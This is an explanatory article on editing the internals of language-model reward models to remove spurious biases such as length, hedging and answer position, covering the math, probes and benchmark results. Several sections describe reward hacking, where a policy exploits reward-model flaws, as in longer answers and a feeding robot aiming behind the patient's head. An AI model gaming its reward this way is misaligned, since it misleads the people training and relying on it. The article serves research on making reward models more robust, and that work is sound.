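# Removing spurious features from language-model reward models by editing their internals

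## What is a spurious feature in a reward model, and where can it be removed?

A reward model is a language model adapted to rate how good a response to a prompt is with a single number. This score substitutes for human judgement where asking people each time would be too slow or expensive. Developers mainly use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a late stage in the training of many chat assistants, where the scores determine which responses the training makes more likely. Developers also use reward models to choose the best of several drafts and to filter training data. The language model that writes the responses is called the *policy*.

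Reward models often give higher scores for things that do not make an answer better, such as length, a confident tone or agreement with the user. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found such biases in all five reward models they tested, including one that led a public ranking at the time. Several research groups have tried to remove these biases by editing the reward model's internals without retraining it. Nearly all of this work dates from 2025 and 2026 and uses open reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, so it is uncertain whether the findings apply to the reward models that large commercial developers use internally.

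### From preference pairs to a single number

The training data consist of comparisons. For a prompt x, a person (or another model) looks at two responses and marks one as preferred, y₁, and the other as rejected, y₂. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a judge prefers the first response:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

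Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, which means minimising the following loss over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

If the two scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response scores two points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only differences between scores matter, because adding the same constant to every score changes neither the probability nor the loss. A score of 4.5 therefore means little without the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

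A language model handles text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each token every layer produces a list of numbers, usually a few hundred to a few thousand of them, called an activation. To build the usual kind of reward model, developers take the activation that the last layer produces at the response's last token. This is the *final hidden state*, h. They pass it through a single linear layer, the *reward head*:

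r = w · h + b

Here w is a vector with the same number of entries as h, and b is a constant that cancels whenever two scores are compared. However complicated the layers below are, what they compute about a response affects the score only through this dot product.

### Why the data leave length and quality tangled

Suppose the preferred response in every training pair is one unit better in quality and one unit longer. A reward equal to quality, a reward equal to length, and any weighted average of the two would all separate each pair by one point. They would therefore have the same loss, and more pairs of the same kind would not help to choose between them. In real data the shorter response is sometimes preferred, but quality and length still go together often enough for a reward model to use one in place of the other.

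*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that a fairly mild preference for longer responses in the training data can produce a reward model whose scores correlate strongly with length. The paper used three preference datasets: WebGPT (long answers to questions, with human labels), Stack (technical answers ranked by votes) and RLCD (synthetic dialogues). The labels favored the longer response in 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of pairs respectively. Among responses to the same prompt, the scores of reward models trained on these datasets correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67.

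To see why, they tracked the gap between the two responses' scores in each training pair over several passes through the data. On most pairs the gap stayed near zero. Where it was large, the longer response usually had the higher score, whether or not it was the one labeled as better. A limited set of easy, length-driven examples seems to have had a disproportionate effect on what the reward models learned.

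A *spurious feature* is a property of a response that changes the reward without making the response better. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) formally define a feature as spurious if the expected true reward doesn't depend on it once the prompt and all the other features are fixed. The definition is relative to a particular collection of prompts and responses, so the same property can be spurious in one collection and relevant in another. Length is hard to classify because a longer explanation may well contain more information. Fein and colleagues therefore ask only that length make no difference to the reward when the correctness of the answer stays the same.

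In an example from *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) scored three explanations of Schrödinger's cat with an open 8-billion-parameter reward model. The correct explanation, which described the thought experiment as an illustration of superposition, scored 4.48. Changing one word, so that it wrongly named entanglement, lowered the score to 4.47. Adding a closing clause about "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66.

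### How a policy turns a scoring bias into a habit

A bias of only 0.18 points becomes harmful once we select responses for high scores. The simplest way to select them is *best-of-N*, which draws N responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. With the three explanations above, best-of-3 returns the long wrong answer.

Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the policy itself. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, and the algorithm computes an "advantage" for each:

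advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

It then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. For the three explanations, the mean is 4.54 and the standard deviation is 0.087, so the correct answer gets an advantage of −0.65, the short wrong one −0.76 and the long wrong one +1.41. When the responses to a prompt are about equally good, their rewards lie close together, and dividing by the small standard deviation turns a slight preference for length into a full-sized training signal. This repeats over thousands of prompts, and the policy ends up writing longer answers everywhere.

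Developers usually restrain this with a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of a reference policy, normally its starting point. With a penalty of strength β, the ideal end point of training has a known form:

new probability of y ∝ reference probability of y × exp(r(x, y) / β)

If two responses are equally good but a spurious feature makes one score higher by δ, training to this optimum multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response over the other by exp(δ/β). With δ = 0.18 and β = 0.02, the β that Lamparth and colleagues used in one run, the factor is about 8,100. Actual runs may not reach the optimum, and GRPO's rescaling of rewards changes the arithmetic, but the example illustrates how a small bias in the reward can greatly change the odds.

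When Singhal and colleagues trained a policy on the WebGPT reward with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older algorithm from which GRPO derives, the average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens. When they compared only responses of similar length, 2% of the improvement in reward remained. The figure was 53% on the Stack dataset, so the dependence on length varies a lot between datasets. They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Simulated judges preferred the resulting WebGPT policy to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may also have had a length bias.

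This is a case of *reward hacking*, in which the policy raises its reward by exploiting flaws in the reward model rather than by answering better. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied the general pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a "gold" reward model in place of human judges. As they optimized a policy against a proxy reward model, moving it further from its starting point, its gold score first rose and then fell.

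*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) also accounts for the amount of preference data. In its model, the true gain can be at most σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}), where σ is the spread of true quality among responses, K the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, and p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Because of the logarithm, ten times as many comparisons make only about 2.3 more units of divergence useful. The proxy in this model has errors from scarce and noisy data but no systematic preference for any surface cue, so a length bias would be an additional source of error.

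### Directions, sparse autoencoders and the three places to edit

Editing a reward model requires locating the unwanted property inside it. The simplest way is to find a *direction*, a unit vector v in activation space along which the property varies. If v is a direction for hedging, the dot product v · h should be higher for "I'm not entirely sure, but I think it is Paris" than for "It is Paris". *Projecting out* the direction means subtracting the activation's component along v. An *edit strength* controls how much of the component to subtract. A strength of 0 changes nothing, 1 removes the whole component, and anything above 1 reverses it. At strength 1, the reward equation gives a change in score of −(v · h)(w · v), so the edit changes the score only to the extent that the response has the property and the reward head gives weight to it.

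To find a direction, researchers need examples that they have already sorted by the property in question. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) starts without labels. It is a separate network, trained on a large number of activations, that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …, with nearly all of the f's equal to zero

Each dictionary entry is a *feature* with its own direction d, and f is how strongly it is active. Some features correspond to properties people can recognise, such as apologetic phrasing or bulleted lists, but someone has to read the texts that activate a feature to find out what it represents. *Feature ablation* sets one feature's f to zero and rebuilds the activation without it. Because the sum only approximates h, rebuilding can shift the reward slightly even when no feature is ablated.

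There are three places to make such changes:

- **An intermediate activation**, somewhere in the middle layers. All later layers then work from the altered activation, so the edit can stop a cue before it mixes with other information. The effect on the reward is correspondingly hard to predict.
- **The final hidden state.** Only the dot product with w remains, and the effect on the score follows from the formula above.
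- **The reward head.** Here h stays as it is and the vector w changes, once and permanently, so that the reward model runs afterwards with no additional step.

Other remedies either leave the reward model's internals alone or rebuild them entirely. Developers can *retrain the reward model* on better data. When Singhal and colleagues balanced their datasets by length, the correlation between reward and length on WebGPT fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, which is close to guessing. On RLCD, the correlation barely changed.

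They can also add an *outside penalty* to the score, such as subtracting a fixed amount for every hundred tokens. This works only for properties that can be measured separately. Tokens are easy to count, but measuring misplaced confidence or flattery takes another model. Even for length, the penalty that Singhal and colleagues tried made PPO training fail on two of the three datasets. Or they can *steer the policy* by adding a vector to its activations as it generates text. This changes the output of that policy but doesn't fix the reward model, so the next policy trained on it gets the same faulty reward. Editing the reward model corrects the scores used in best-of-N, data filtering and reinforcement learning, with no change to the training algorithm.

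### What an edit has to show

An edit should, first of all, make the reward depend less on the cue. The cleanest test compares responses that differ in the cue but not in substance. RM-Bench does this for length and formatting. Liu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write a correct and an incorrect answer to each of 1,327 prompts in chat, code, mathematics and safety, except that an uncensored model wrote the bad answers to harmful prompts. They then put each answer into a concise style, a detailed style, and a detailed style with Markdown formatting. Comparing every correct version with every incorrect version for the same prompt gives a three-by-three grid.

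*Hard accuracy* is the average accuracy over the three cells in which the correct answer has the plainer style and the wrong answer the more elaborate one. Guessing gives 50%, and in 2024 state-of-the-art reward models scored only 46.6%. A reward model that simply scored shorter answers higher would have very high Hard accuracy but very low Easy accuracy, the average over the three opposite cells. A gain in Hard accuracy is therefore convincing only if accuracy doesn't fall in the rest of the grid.

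The edit should also preserve *preference accuracy*, the share of response pairs in which the preferred response scores higher. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the usual check on general accuracy, is a somewhat stricter test. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus (whether an answer stays on topic) and ties. In the first five, the reward model must score the one correct response above three incorrect ones, so guessing yields 25%. The ties domain has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Its score depends on whether every right answer beats every wrong one, and on whether the margin between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. The overall score is a plain average of the six domains, so a six-point loss in one domain lowers it by one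 point.

Finally, a policy that optimises against the edited reward model should exploit it less. Accuracy is a poor substitute for testing this. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and the quality of best-of-16 selection. But in PPO training with 17 reward models, the scores largely failed to predict policy quality. Reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, and some high scorers produced much worse ones because they came from a different base model than the policy.

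A reward model can rank held-out pairs accurately and still produce a bad policy. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used 52,326 comparisons to train a reward model for a robot that feeds a patient, and it ranked 97.6% of held-out pairs correctly. In nearly all of the training examples the spoon approached from the front, so the signed distance to the mouth predicted success almost as well as the actual distance. The policy trained on this reward moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. It scored 277 on the learned reward, where a policy that fed the patient properly scored 124. On the true reward, the two policies scored −27 and 129. No held-out pair resembled the trained policy's behaviour. For this reason, Lamparth and colleagues argue for testing an edit on the responses of a policy trained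 under the edited reward, and for tracking cues other than the one removed, since the policy may exploit those instead.

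## How is a biased direction found and projected out?

Fein and colleagues (ICML 2026) edit the reward model's final hidden state. They compute a direction for each bias from labelled examples and project it out whenever the model scores a response. The method, which they call "mechanistic reward shaping", uses only averages and dot products.

### From pairs of responses to a probe

The method starts with pairs of responses that differ, as far as possible, only in the unwanted property. For hedging, Fein and colleagues keep the question and answer fixed and change only the wording around them, as in the Paris example above. For length, they used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open 8-billion-parameter chat model, solve each problem 100 times, kept one correct solution, and told the same model to make it at least two to three times longer without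 changing the answer. The concise solutions averaged 171 words and the long ones 477.

The reward model then reads every response, and the researchers record the final hidden state h for each. If μ₊ is the average of h over the responses with the property and μ₋ the average over those without it, the *difference-of-means probe* is

p = (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖

Dividing the difference by its length makes p a unit vector. Differences between questions appear in both groups, so the subtraction cancels them. Features that vary systematically with the property remain, so if the longer solutions also tend to be more formal, the probe will partly capture formality.

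This way of finding a direction predates its use on reward models. In *Null It Out* (2020), Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect an attribute in a set of vectors, projected out the direction the classifier used, and repeated the process with a new classifier trained on what was left. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues replaced the classifiers with the difference between the two group means. Their method removed gender from word embeddings (vectors that represent single words) with one projection instead of the 10 to 15 the iterative method needed, and it changed the rest of the space less. They also note that a few outliers can pull a mean away from most of the data, which skews the projection. A few garbled rewrites could presumably skew a length probe in the same way.

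### The subtraction

With the probe in hand, the edit is one line:

h′ = h − α(p · h)p

Here α is the edit strength, which Fein and colleagues set to 1 in every experiment except the one on stated confidence. The unchanged reward head then computes the score from h′.

When several biases are removed at once, their probes may overlap, so subtracting the component along each probe can remove too much. Suppose two unit-length probes have a dot product of 0.8, and an activation lies entirely along the first. Subtracting its component along each probe would remove the whole activation and then a further 64% of it along the first probe, leaving a negative component in that direction. Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation prevents this. It keeps the first probe, subtracts from the second its component along the first, rescales the remainder to unit length, and continues in the same way with any further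 probes. The resulting directions are at right angles, so the edit subtracts each part of the activation only once.

### What the projection guarantees

Write Δ for the difference μ₊ − μ₋ between the two group averages. Since p is simply Δ scaled to unit length, the component of Δ along p is all of Δ. The edit is linear, so it acts on the averages just as it acts on single activations:

Δ′ = Δ − α(p · Δ)p = (1 − α)Δ

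Taking the dot product with the reward head gives the average reward gap between the two groups after the edit:

w · Δ′ = (1 − α)(w · Δ)

At α = 0.5 half of the gap remains, and at α = 1 none of it does. At α = 1.5 a gap of half the original size appears with the opposite sign. This holds for any w, so the same subtraction works whether the reward model scores long answers too high or too low. It also holds for several probes together, because the original differences all lie in the span of the orthogonalised probes.

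A small example shows the effect on a ranking. Let the final hidden state have only two entries, correctness and length, and let the reward head be w = (2, 1). A short correct answer at (1, 1) scores 3, and a long wrong one at (0, 4) scores 4. Suppose the length probe is perfectly clean, p = (0, 1). At α = 1 the edit sets the length entry to zero, and the two answers now score 2 and 0. We would get the same scores by leaving the activations alone and changing the reward head to (2, 0), since in general

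w · h′ = (w − α(w · p)p) · h

At α = 0.5 the equivalent head is (2, 0.5), which already puts the correct answer ahead, 2.5 to 2. At α = 2 the head is (2, −1), and the edit is so strong that it replaces the bias toward long answers with a bias toward short ones. A long correct answer at (1, 4) would score −2, while a short wrong one at (0, 1) would score −1.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues proved in *LEACE* (2023) that two groups of activations have the same mean if and only if no linear classifier can tell them apart better than a constant guess, as measured by any convex loss (the family that includes the usual training losses). At α = 1 the means are equal, so even a newly trained linear head could not recover the property from the examples that defined the probe. Fein and colleagues use the plain projection rather than LEACE's, which also makes the means equal but changes the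 activations as little as possible on average.

### Averages and single pairs

Reward models rank individual responses, but the guarantee covers only averages. The two-entry example can be extended to two questions, each with a long and a short answer. The long answer differs from the short one by (0.5, 3) on the first question and by (−0.5, 3) on the second. The average difference is (0, 3), so the probe is still (0, 1). Before the edit, the long answers lead by 4 points and 2 points. After the edit, the first long answer leads by 1 point and the second trails by 1, so the average gap is zero.

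Here the remaining gaps come from correctness, which the reward should respond to, but the algebra doesn't guarantee this. If the longer response led by 1 point in nine pairs and trailed by 9 in the tenth, the average gap would be zero, but the longer response would still win 90% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about embeddings of medical images, showing that a linear score can still distinguish groups with equal means when measured by pairwise ranking.

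The equality is also specific to the examples used to fit the probe. Johansson (2024), in *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?*, shows that the projection leaves an unusual pattern in those examples. The two group averages now coincide, so leaving one item out moves its own group's average slightly away from it, and the item ends up nearer to the other group's average. A classifier that assigns each item to the nearest average, computed without that item, therefore gets every item wrong, except any that sit exactly on the average. If the activations held no information about the property, the classifier would be right about half the time with groups of equal size. A test on the probe's own examples would therefore be weak evidence about new responses. Lamparth and colleagues add that the edit removes a direction in activation space, not length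 itself, so how much it reduces the dependence on length has to be measured.

### Length, including reward models that mark it down

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models. Three of them, Skywork-Llama-8B, Skywork-Qwen-8B and Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, come from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and share a training procedure but start from different language models. The other two are AllenAI-Llama-8B, from the Allen Institute for AI, and DeBERTa, an older and much weaker reward model from the OpenAssistant project.

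In the length test, each GSM8K question came with a wrong solution averaging 184 words, about as long as the concise correct one. The test measures how often the correct solution scores above the wrong one, both when the correct solution is concise and when it is long. A reward model without a length bias should do equally well on both.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer wins, before → after | Long correct answer wins, before → after |
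|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

DeBERTa has the familiar bias toward longer solutions. Its accuracy is near chance when the solutions are equally long, but high when the correct one is longer. The edit removed 37 points of accuracy that had come from length alone. On a benchmark whose correct answers happen to be longer, this drop would have looked like damage to the model.

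The four newer reward models have the opposite bias. Each became more likely to score a wrong solution above a correct one when the correct one was lengthened. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers, which seems to have overcorrected. The projection shrank the accuracy gap between concise and long answers from 25.0 to 6.4 points for AllenAI-Llama-8B, from 13.9 to 3.1 for Skywork-Qwen-8B and from 11.8 to 3.0 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, while barely reducing accuracy on the concise answers. A conventional length penalty would have made all of these models worse. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the best of the five on general benchmarks, the change on long answers was not statistically significant.

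### Hedged answers

Fein and colleagues start from the premise that a capable reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a direct wrong answer last. They tested this ranking on four multiple-choice datasets: GSM8K-MC (a version of the GSM8K mathematics problems), MMLU, PlausibleQA and BigBench. They reserved between 500 and 1,172 examples from each dataset for the probes.

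Before the edit, the reward models gave hedged answers lower scores almost regardless of content. Skywork-Llama-8B scored a hedged wrong answer above the same answer stated directly in only 0.7% of cases on GSM8K-MC and 2.4% on MMLU. AllenAI-Llama-8B was an exception on PlausibleQA, at 62.6%. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong answer was direct, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points across the five models. After the projection, this penalty was between −3.6 and 1.8 points for every model.

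Fein and colleagues split the questions by whether the reward model ranked the plain answers correctly, then compared its scores for the direct and hedged versions of the correct answer. Before the edit, Skywork-Qwen-8B scored the direct version higher on MMLU in 99.8% of cases when it ranked the plain answers correctly and in 98.7% when it didn't. After the edit, the figures were 69.6% and 49.7%. When the ranking was right, the direct version scored higher more often than not in all 20 combinations of reward model and dataset. When the ranking was wrong, the hedged version scored higher more often than not in 18 of the 20, with both exceptions on GSM8K-MC. It appears that a large uniform penalty on hedging had masked a smaller signal related to the reward model's competence, which survived because it varies from pair to pair and the projection removes only the average.

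The edit does not fully achieve the desired ranking. When Skywork-Qwen-8B ranks the plain answers correctly on MMLU, it now scores the hedged correct answer above the direct one in about 30% of cases, up from almost none. That is a worse result for questions that a reward model can answer. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often the policy's confident answers are wrong.

### Answer position

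Position bias means that a correct answer's score depends on its place in a list of options. In the multiple-choice test, Fein and colleagues moved the correct answer through positions A to D and measured how much accuracy varied. In the free-form test, they wrote the options into a sentence, separated by commas, and compared accuracy when the correct option came first with accuracy when it came last. The multiple-choice edit uses a set of directions for the four letters, which are made orthogonal with the Gram–Schmidt process.

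DeBERTa strongly favoured the last option, and its bias fell the most. The standard deviation of its accuracy across the four positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points on GSM8K-MC and from 26.7 to 2.7 on PlausibleQA. The newer reward models favoured the first option over the last and changed much less. On GSM8K-MC, the standard deviation went from 10.8 to 7.9 for AllenAI-Llama-8B, from 7.8 to 6.4 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, and from 7.6 to 7.7 for Skywork-Llama-8B. In the free-form test with GSM8K questions, the gap between first and last fell from 24.3 to 19.1 points for Skywork-Llama-8B. The bias grew slightly in a few cases. For example, the free-form gap for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B on MMLU rose from 3.3 to 5.5 points.

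In a separate check, Fein and colleagues applied the iterative method of Ravfogel and colleagues to the same final-layer activations and measured how well a linear classifier could detect each property before and after they removed one direction. They used AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random example with the property above one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For position in Skywork-Qwen-8B, AUC fell from 0.935 to 0.524. One direction therefore held nearly all the information about position that a linear classifier could use, yet the spread in accuracy hardly changed. Perhaps the order of the options shifts the score of each position and also affects how well the lower layers separate right from wrong answers. An edit at the last layer that removes average differences could correct only the shift in scores.

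Projecting out one direction also left classifiers close to chance at detecting hedging, with AUCs between 0.516 and 0.561. The same happened for length in AllenAI-Llama-8B, where the AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.509. In Skywork-Qwen-0.6B it was still 0.770, so this small reward model seems to represent length along several directions. Its length gap on GSM8K still shrank by three-quarters. The reward head's score depends on the activation along a single vector, so information a classifier finds in other directions need not affect it. For agreement with the user, however, projecting out a probe reduced helpful agreement as well as harmful agreement.

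### Stated confidence and the choice of strength

Fein and colleagues varied α only in the calibration experiment. They appended "confidence: low", "confidence: medium" or "confidence: high" to each correct response and recorded which version scored highest. They also recorded whether the reward model ranked the correct response above the wrong ones without a confidence statement. In a well-calibrated reward model the two should correlate, with high confidence scoring best on the questions that the model ranks correctly. The table gives the Spearman (rank) correlation between them, before the edit and after projecting out probes for the three confidence levels. Each figure is uncertain by less than 0.01.

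| Reward model | No edit | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | −0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Full removal doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B, to the highest value in the table, but cut it by almost two-thirds for Skywork-Llama-8B. The two reward models built on Llama did best with half-strength removal, although the gain for Skywork-Llama-8B was negligible. Fein and colleagues suggest that when a reward model has a strong blanket preference for confident statements, the probes mainly capture that preference. They suggest that when the model was already fairly well calibrated, the same directions also carry information about whether the answer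 is right, which full removal discards.

The collapse at α = 1.5 fits the (1 − α) formula. The average preference for "high" becomes an average preference for "low" at half the size. That may be enough for one label to score higher on nearly every question again, and a label that never changes can't correlate with anything. In practice, α = 1 has the clean guarantee but isn't reliably the best value. Finding a better one takes labelled answers, plus a second labelled set to check that the gain doesn't just come from picking the best of several values.

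### How far the probes carry to unseen data

All the length results so far come from GSM8K, and the length probe's direction was also computed from rewritten GSM8K arithmetic solutions. To test whether the probe works elsewhere, Fein and colleagues applied it to RewardBench 2, which has much more varied responses, including answers to chat, safety and factual questions. The probe removed nearly all of the association between reward and length in DeBERTa, lowering the rank correlation from 0.611 to 0.067. The edits barely changed average accuracy on RewardBench 2.

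The evidence for the newer reward models is ambiguous. Their correlations were already positive before the edit and rose after it, from 0.369 to 0.441 for AllenAI-Llama-8B, from 0.465 to 0.496 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B and from 0.296 to 0.305 for Skywork-Qwen-8B. The paper also reports a rise from 0.267 to 0.305 for Skywork-Llama-8B, but the interval printed beside the new value, 0.256 to 0.298, doesn't contain it, so at least one of these numbers is wrong. According to the paper, only the rise for AllenAI-Llama-8B was statistically significant.

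Fein and colleagues interpret the increases as the intended correction, because these reward models had been penalizing long answers on GSM8K. This fits their definition of length bias, which doesn't require an overall correlation of zero. But RewardBench 2 doesn't hold quality fixed while length varies, so a higher correlation could mean either that good long answers are now scored fairly or that the edit added a preference for length in domains where there was no penalty to remove. DeBERTa's result is much easier to interpret, because such a large correlation in a reward model that performs near chance is unlikely to reflect quality.

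To test the hedging probe, they instead collected the 257 cases in RewardBench 2 where the edit changed which response scored higher. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 rate the uncertainty in each response from 1 to 10, without telling it which version of the reward model had favoured which response. The average was 2.40 for the responses the original reward models favoured and 3.29 for those the edited ones favoured. The probe therefore acts on hedging outside its template, though the ratings don't show that the more hedged responses were better.

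The edits also changed the scale of the rewards. In Skywork-Qwen-8B, the average margin between preferred and rejected responses in RewardBench 2 shrank from 10.68 to 7.64 with the hedging probe and to 6.94 with the position probes. In another Skywork reward model, the hedging probe reduced it from 20.22 to 5.23. Rankings can stay the same after such a change, but training with a fixed KL penalty depends on the size of reward differences, so an edited reward would change the policy less unless the developers adjusted the penalty. GRPO would largely cancel a uniform shrinkage because it divides by the group's standard deviation.

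For best-of-N selection on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, Fein and colleagues built a new length probe rather than reusing the one from GSM8K, because they held that the choice of construction data matters in open-ended settings. They built it from the two longest and two shortest of 64 responses to each of 293 prompts. This method needs no human labels because a program can count the words, whereas a new hedging probe would need a person or another model to write or sort the examples.

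## Can the bias be removed by editing only the reward head?

Fein and colleagues project directions out of the final hidden state, but as the two-entry example showed, changing the reward head instead can give the same scores. Two later methods, both with Shuang Liu as first author, edit the head. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, June 2026) builds the correction from the reward model's own mistakes. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, September 2026) corrects for named attributes, such as length or flattery, which are chosen separately for each dataset.

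### Why the two edits give the same scores

The equivalence extends from one direction to several. Take K directions p₁, …, p_K at right angles to one another, and let P be the operation that keeps only the part of a vector lying along them:

Ph = (p₁ · h)p₁ + … + (p_K · h)p_K

Projecting the directions out of the final hidden state at strength α gives h′ = h − αPh, and the score becomes

w · h′ = w · h − α[(p₁ · w)(p₁ · h) + … + (p_K · w)(p_K · h)]

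Swapping w and h inside the square brackets changes nothing. We can therefore subtract the component from either vector:

w · h′ = (w − αPw) · h

This holds for every response and every strength. At α = 1, the edited head w − Pw is also the closest vector to w that gives no weight to any of the K directions. The edit changes only this one vector, which has 1,024 to 6,144 entries in the reward models that HARVE covers. But it corrects all responses in the same way. An activation edit could be applied to only some prompts, which would amount to using a different head for those prompts.

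Editing only the head can't reproduce an edit at an earlier layer, because nonlinear layers follow that edit. Suppose a middle layer holds two numbers for each response, quality q and length l, and the next layer passes max(0, q + l − 2) to the head. A response with q = 3 and l = 2 gives 3, and one with q = 4 and l = 0 gives 2. If we set l to zero in the middle layer, the outputs become 1 and 2. To get these scores from the original outputs, the head would have to multiply the first by a third and the second by one, and no single weight can do both. Many language models also rescale the activation just before the head, so even an edit immediately before that rescaling is not exactly equivalent to a head edit.

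Removing directions from the last layer's hidden state therefore gives the same scores as removing them from the reward head. The edit's effect depends on which directions it removes, how many, and how strongly.

### HARVE's benchmark of flawed answers

HARVE needs pairs of responses to the same question, one good ("gold") and one flawed ("hacked"). Liu and colleagues built RewardHackBench, a benchmark of 1,203 such pairs covering 13 kinds of flaw. For 784 of the pairs, two attorneys admitted to the New York Bar drafted or revised questions and correct answers on law, policy and compliance. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, then rewrote each answer to introduce one flaw while keeping its length and structure. Three law students reviewed the pairs. The hacked responses are only 1% longer on average, so a preference for length explains little of the result.

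The eight kinds of legal flaw include invented citations, a missing element of a legal test, a reversed burden of proof, and "hedge stripping", which deletes words such as "likely" and presents conclusions as certain. In one pair, a tenant has withheld rent over broken heating and mould. The hacked answer gives similar advice but cites a court case that does not exist. The other 419 pairs come from LLMBar, an existing test of whether evaluators notice when a polished answer fails to follow the instruction.

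The paper tests eight open reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on the 967 test pairs. The models scored the gold response higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs, and their failures were concentrated in a few categories. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B scored the gold response higher in only 21.4% of the hedge-stripping pairs, which looks like the same penalty on hedging that Fein and colleagues found.

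Many of these flaws do make an answer worse, so they are not spurious features in the sense used so far. For example, a reward model that gives a higher score to an answer that omits an element of a legal test may have failed to detect the omission. HARVE therefore attempts something broader than removing cues that don't affect quality.

### Directions from pairs that fooled the reward model

For each reward model, Liu and colleagues pick the three or four kinds of legal flaw on which it does worst in a training set of 157 pairs. Missing legal elements and hedge stripping were among these targets for all eight models. Within each targeted kind k, they keep only the "fooled" pairs, in which the hacked response scored higher, and average the difference in final hidden state:

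ṽ_k = average of (h_hacked − h_gold) over the fooled pairs, v_k = ṽ_k / ‖ṽ_k‖

The resulting directions overlap, so the method places them side by side as the columns of a matrix and applies singular value decomposition, a standard factorisation that yields a set of perpendicular unit vectors spanning the same space. It then edits the head:

w_new = w − αPw

Gram–Schmidt, which Fein and colleagues use, would produce different perpendicular vectors but the same P, because P depends only on the space the directions span. So the two methods would give identical scores from the same starting directions and strength.

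Their strengths differ because they compare different kinds of pairs. Let m be the average lead of the hacked responses over the gold ones in the fooled pairs of one category. By the same algebra as before, the edit changes this lead to (1 − α)m. Fein and colleagues compare a concise correct answer with a long correct answer, so they want an average lead of zero, which α = 1 gives. In HARVE's pairs the gold response is better, and a tie on average would leave many pairs in the wrong order. Only α above 1 puts the gold responses ahead on average. The eight chosen strengths range from 1.10, for InternLM2-1.8B and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, to 2.50, for RM-Mistral-7B. At 2.50, the gold responses lead by one and a half times the hacked responses' former lead.

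This makes HARVE similar to a small amount of training. The perceptron classifier also learns by shifting its weights along the examples it gets wrong. A gradient step on the Bradley–Terry loss for the fooled pairs would subtract a weighted average of the differences h_hacked − h_gold from the head. HARVE does something close to this in one large step, using 21 to 48 fooled pairs per reward model. The directions may therefore capture general features of bad legal answers, as well as whatever cue misled the reward model.

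### What the filter for fooled pairs does

To examine the filter, Liu and colleagues measured the cosine between the reward head and the average difference h_hacked − h_gold. A positive cosine means the head scores the hacked responses higher on average. Across 31 combinations of reward model and flaw, the cosine averaged −0.05 with all training pairs and +0.24 with only the fooled ones. They take this as evidence that the fooled pairs better isolate the direction the head rewards.

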